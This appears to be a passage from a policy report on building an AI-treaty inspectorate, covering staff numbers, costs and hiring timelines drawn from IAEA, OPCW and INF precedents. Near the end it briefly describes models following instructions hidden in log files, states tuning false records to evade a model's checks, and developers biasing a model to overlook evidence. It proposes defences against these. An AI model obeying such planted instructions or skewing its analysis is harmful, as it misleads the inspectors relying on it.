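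According to the IAEA's *Faces of Safeguards* (2017), more than 800 people worked in the agency's safeguards department in 2017, so there were about two other employees for every inspector. These other employees include engineers who design seals, chemists who analyze samples and programmers who write inspection software. The Dutch paper used a similar ratio, 1.8 support staff for each inspector based at headquarters.

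At this ratio, 213 inspectors would have 426 other staff. These could plausibly be 140 analysts, 130 technicians and laboratory staff, 60 programmers, 20 trainers, 15 lawyers and procedure writers, and 61 people in administration, interpreting and travel. This division is a guess, but the small number of lawyers is realistic, since most of their work comes before the first inspection.

According to the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA's safeguards work had 918 staff and contractors, a regular budget of 138.6 million, and 18.9 million in extra funding. These figures appear to be in euros and from about 2018. That works out to roughly €172,000 per person, including travel and equipment. Allowing for inflation, $200,000 to $300,000 per person is a reasonable range today.

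| | 150 deployable days | IAEA's pace in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified inspectors | 213 | 460 |
| Trainees | 46 to 107 | 99 to 230 |
| Other staff | 426 | 920 |
| Total staff | 685 to 746 | 1,479 to 1,610 |
| Yearly cost | $137 million to $224 million | $296 million to $483 million |

The first column is probably too low, because inspectors who travel that much need more help at headquarters. The second may be too high, because the IAEA's inspectors do some of the work that the 920 others would do. Neither column includes the resident inspectors or the cost of developing and installing network taps and power sensors.

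With 4 million chips declared, a yearly fee of $10 per chip would cover less than a third of the lowest estimate. A fee of about $34 to $56 would cover the range in the first column and still be small compared with the price of a chip.

Getting the money on time may be harder. The United States and China are responsible for 45 percent of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. The same two countries would probably provide most of an AI inspectorate's funding, so it should keep at least six months' spending in reserve.

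### Five months to the first inspection

The United States built an inspectorate quickly in 1988, after it agreed with the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on January 15, and the Defense Department established it on January 26. Its first 40 or so staff, nearly all military, arrived in early February, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. From July 1, the agency had 60 days to inspect 130 Soviet sites.

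It had trained 20 teams of ten people by then. A Soviet official said the Americans carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks (Federation of American Scientists). By the end of May 1989 they had carried out 244 (Federation of American Scientists).

This was possible mainly because the government already employed the people it needed. Some had commanded missile units, and others had been military attachés in Moscow or had helped negotiate the treaty. The first team leaders spoke Russian and had led small units, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. The Defense Department could transfer them without advertising jobs or balancing nationalities, and many presumably already had security clearances. The Air Force flew the inspectors to the Soviet Union.

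The work was also easier to learn than inspecting a data center, because the treaty listed the sites and missiles are large. At the American plant in Utah, Soviet inspectors checked suspicious cargo with a measuring tape and a rod.

At the Votkinsk missile factory, people were ready long before the equipment. A trained team joined the site's staff in July 1988, and for the first six weeks a new team replaced the previous one every 15 days. By mid-September there were also 23 contractors from the American company Hughes, including engineers, electronics technicians, interpreters, medical staff and cooks (Federation of American Scientists).

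The most important instrument, a scanner for checking whether a railcar contained a banned missile, was not working after a year. The American government did not consider the monitoring fully operational without it. An AI inspectorate should expect similar delays with its network taps, which are less mature than the scanner was.

Setting up quickly was expensive. Early estimates were for up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, or about $300,000 per person in 1988. That is more than $800,000 in today's money, several times what the IAEA spends per person, though that figure includes offices and work at sites on three continents.

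### Four years of preparation at the OPCW

The OPCW had much longer to prepare. Governments set up its preparatory commission in January 1993, and the treaty was to take effect 180 days after its 65th ratification, which came on October 31, 1996. In an interview published by the Stanley Center, the OPCW's spokesman said people had expected the treaty to take effect two years earlier than it did.

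According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997), the commission agreed on equipment specifications, bought about 15,000 items and opened a laboratory before the treaty took effect on April 29, 1997. The last required ratification released a budget for the final phase and raised the authorized staff from 123 to 229. In January 1997, 148 people began training as inspectors. Shortly before the treaty took effect, only 175 of the authorized posts were filled.

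The OPCW eventually hired 122 inspectors and four assistants from that class (OPCW, 1998). They came from 48 countries, with five from the United States and six from China. By late January 1998 they had carried out 134 inspections in 22 countries, and 79 more trainees were starting a six-month course.

| | US agency | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| From creation to first inspections | Just over five months | More than four years |
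| First inspectors | About 200, mostly military | 126, from 48 countries |
| Inspections | 244 in the first treaty year | 134 in about nine months |
| Main advantage | Staff already on the government's payroll | Time to agree on rules, buy equipment and find a broad mix of staff |

The OPCW also had help from its members. The Netherlands provided the commission's headquarters rent-free, and a dozen other countries offered places for the second class to train. The approved budgets came to about 146 million guilders, very roughly $80 million at the time. But two weeks before the treaty took effect, members still owed more than a third of the final phase's 30.4 million guilders.

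The American method of borrowing staff would suit an AI treaty under which the United States and China inspected each other, because both could draw on military computing centers, national laboratories and customs services. The method would not suit a neutral body with many members, which has no army to borrow from. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the missile officer, who knew both the weapon and how the other side handled it.

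### AI systems as analysts

AI might make the inspectorate smaller, since much of an analyst's work is reading and comparing documents. The IAEA is developing AI applications for safeguards (IAEA 2025), and in June 2026 Japan told the agency's board that AI could make safeguards more effective and efficient (Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna). Whether AI can replace most analysts depends on the task.

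| Task | What AI could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Match millions of serial numbers, sales and repairs | Ask states about the gaps |
| Trade and company records | Translate documents and connect shell companies | Decide whether the link is real |
| Satellite images | Flag new cooling equipment | Weigh innocent explanations |
| Training code and logs | Write scripts, rerun jobs and look for inconsistencies | Judge whether a record is fabricated |
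| Site visits | Suggest which servers to open | Open them, question staff and negotiate access |
| Findings | Draft the report and look for weak arguments | Sign it and answer the accused state |

Suppose AI did 70 percent of the work of the 140 analysts, saving 98 posts. If it flagged 1,500 oddities a week and a person needed 20 minutes to check each one, that would take 500 hours a week, or about 14 analysts. The net saving would be 84 posts, or about 12 percent of the whole staff. Most of the non-analysts install equipment, visit sites or support the people who do.

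Automation doesn't always reduce inspections as much as planners hope. The IAEA estimated that sending data from its instruments to headquarters saved about 277 inspection days in 2010. But in its yearly figures from 1980 to 2022, more remote data is associated with slightly more inspection days, possibly because it gives inspectors more to follow up. AI could have the same effect, and would also help cheats produce convincing invoices and logs.

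Choosing the model would be politically difficult because the best ones come from the American and Chinese companies the inspectorate would inspect. China would have good reason to distrust an American model's analysis of Chinese training logs, because the developer could have trained it to overlook or exaggerate certain evidence. The inspectorate also couldn't send confidential logs to a company's servers.

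An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would solve the second problem because the inspectorate could run it on its own computers. All members could also test it. But a state that planned to cheat could download it too and adjust its false records until they passed the model's checks. The inspectorate could make this harder by training its copy further on secret examples, but then members would have to trust the people who did the training.

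It would be better for an American and a Chinese model to examine the same evidence separately and for human analysts to review every disagreement. This would protect against a bias in one model, but not against a mistake that both make, such as following an instruction that the operator had hidden in a log file. So analysts would also need to check a random sample of the records that both models had cleared. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the cleared records were wrong.

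They should do this without knowing which country a record came from or what the models had concluded. Scientists at the IAEA's laboratory likewise analyze dust samples without knowing where inspectors took them. A separate team should also plant false records to measure how many the models miss. Evaluation staff are well suited to that work because it is close to what they do now.

Small members might gain the most from AI. A country with three analysts could use its own model to check the inspectorate's reasoning. Today, it would have to accept that reasoning or ask a larger ally for help.

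### A hiring sequence

The OPCW's 180 days of notice would be enough time for an AI inspectorate's training course, but not for the first inspectors to become fully competent. If the OPCW's experience is a guide, about 15 percent of trainees will not become inspectors, so the inspectorate would have to train 250 people to get 213. Training space is also a limit, because 25 teams of ten, each doing a two-week mock inspection, would occupy a single server hall for 50 weeks.

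The institutes could probably lend about one in ten of their technical staff without much harm to their own work. That is roughly ten people from UK AISI, three to eight from CAISSI, and four from the EU AI Office's safety unit, or about 20 in all.

| Time | Inspectorate's hiring | Institute staff on loan |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months before the treaty takes effect, as negotiations begin | 15 people: lawyers, engineers and former inspectors, who draft and test the rules | 4 machine-learning engineers, to try definitions on real training logs |
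| 24 months before, when states sign | 60 more: managers, recruiters, trainers, equipment engineers and experienced team leaders | 6, to build tools for rerunning jobs and test AI models for the analysts |
| 18 months before | First 125 trainees, and the first technicians and register analysts | 10, as instructors and makers of fabricated records |
| 12 months before | Second 125 trainees, and most other analysts | 10, in the same roles |
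| 6 months before | Remaining support staff; states receive inspectors' names for approval | 15, who also join trial visits |
| First 4 months, while states file their chip registers | Replacements for people who leave | 20, to check declared training runs |
| Months 5 to 10 | Next class of trainees | 20, falling to 10 as the inspectorate's own analysts qualify |

The last row covers a first, longer inspection of every site. If each takes 80 person-days, twice as many as a routine visit, all 213 inspectors working on nothing else could finish in six months. The second class would not yet be fully competent, so its members should work beside people from the first. At the IAEA's pace in the field, these inspections would take more than a year.

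The main risk is hiring for a treaty that never takes effect. The first trainees have to start 18 months before it does, and nobody can predict when the last necessary country will ratify. Keeping 250 people waiting for two years would cost $100 million to $150 million, and many would leave. To avoid this, the treaty could take effect 18 months after the last necessary ratification. Recruitment would be finished before that ratification, and contracts would start on the day it happens.

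If governments could not wait that long, the United States and China could each borrow about 100 people and start inspecting each other after perhaps six months, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1988. The international corps could train alongside them and take over site by site. These first teams could include a few evaluators from each country's own institutes, but would mostly need people who had worked in data centers and could leave their jobs at short notice.
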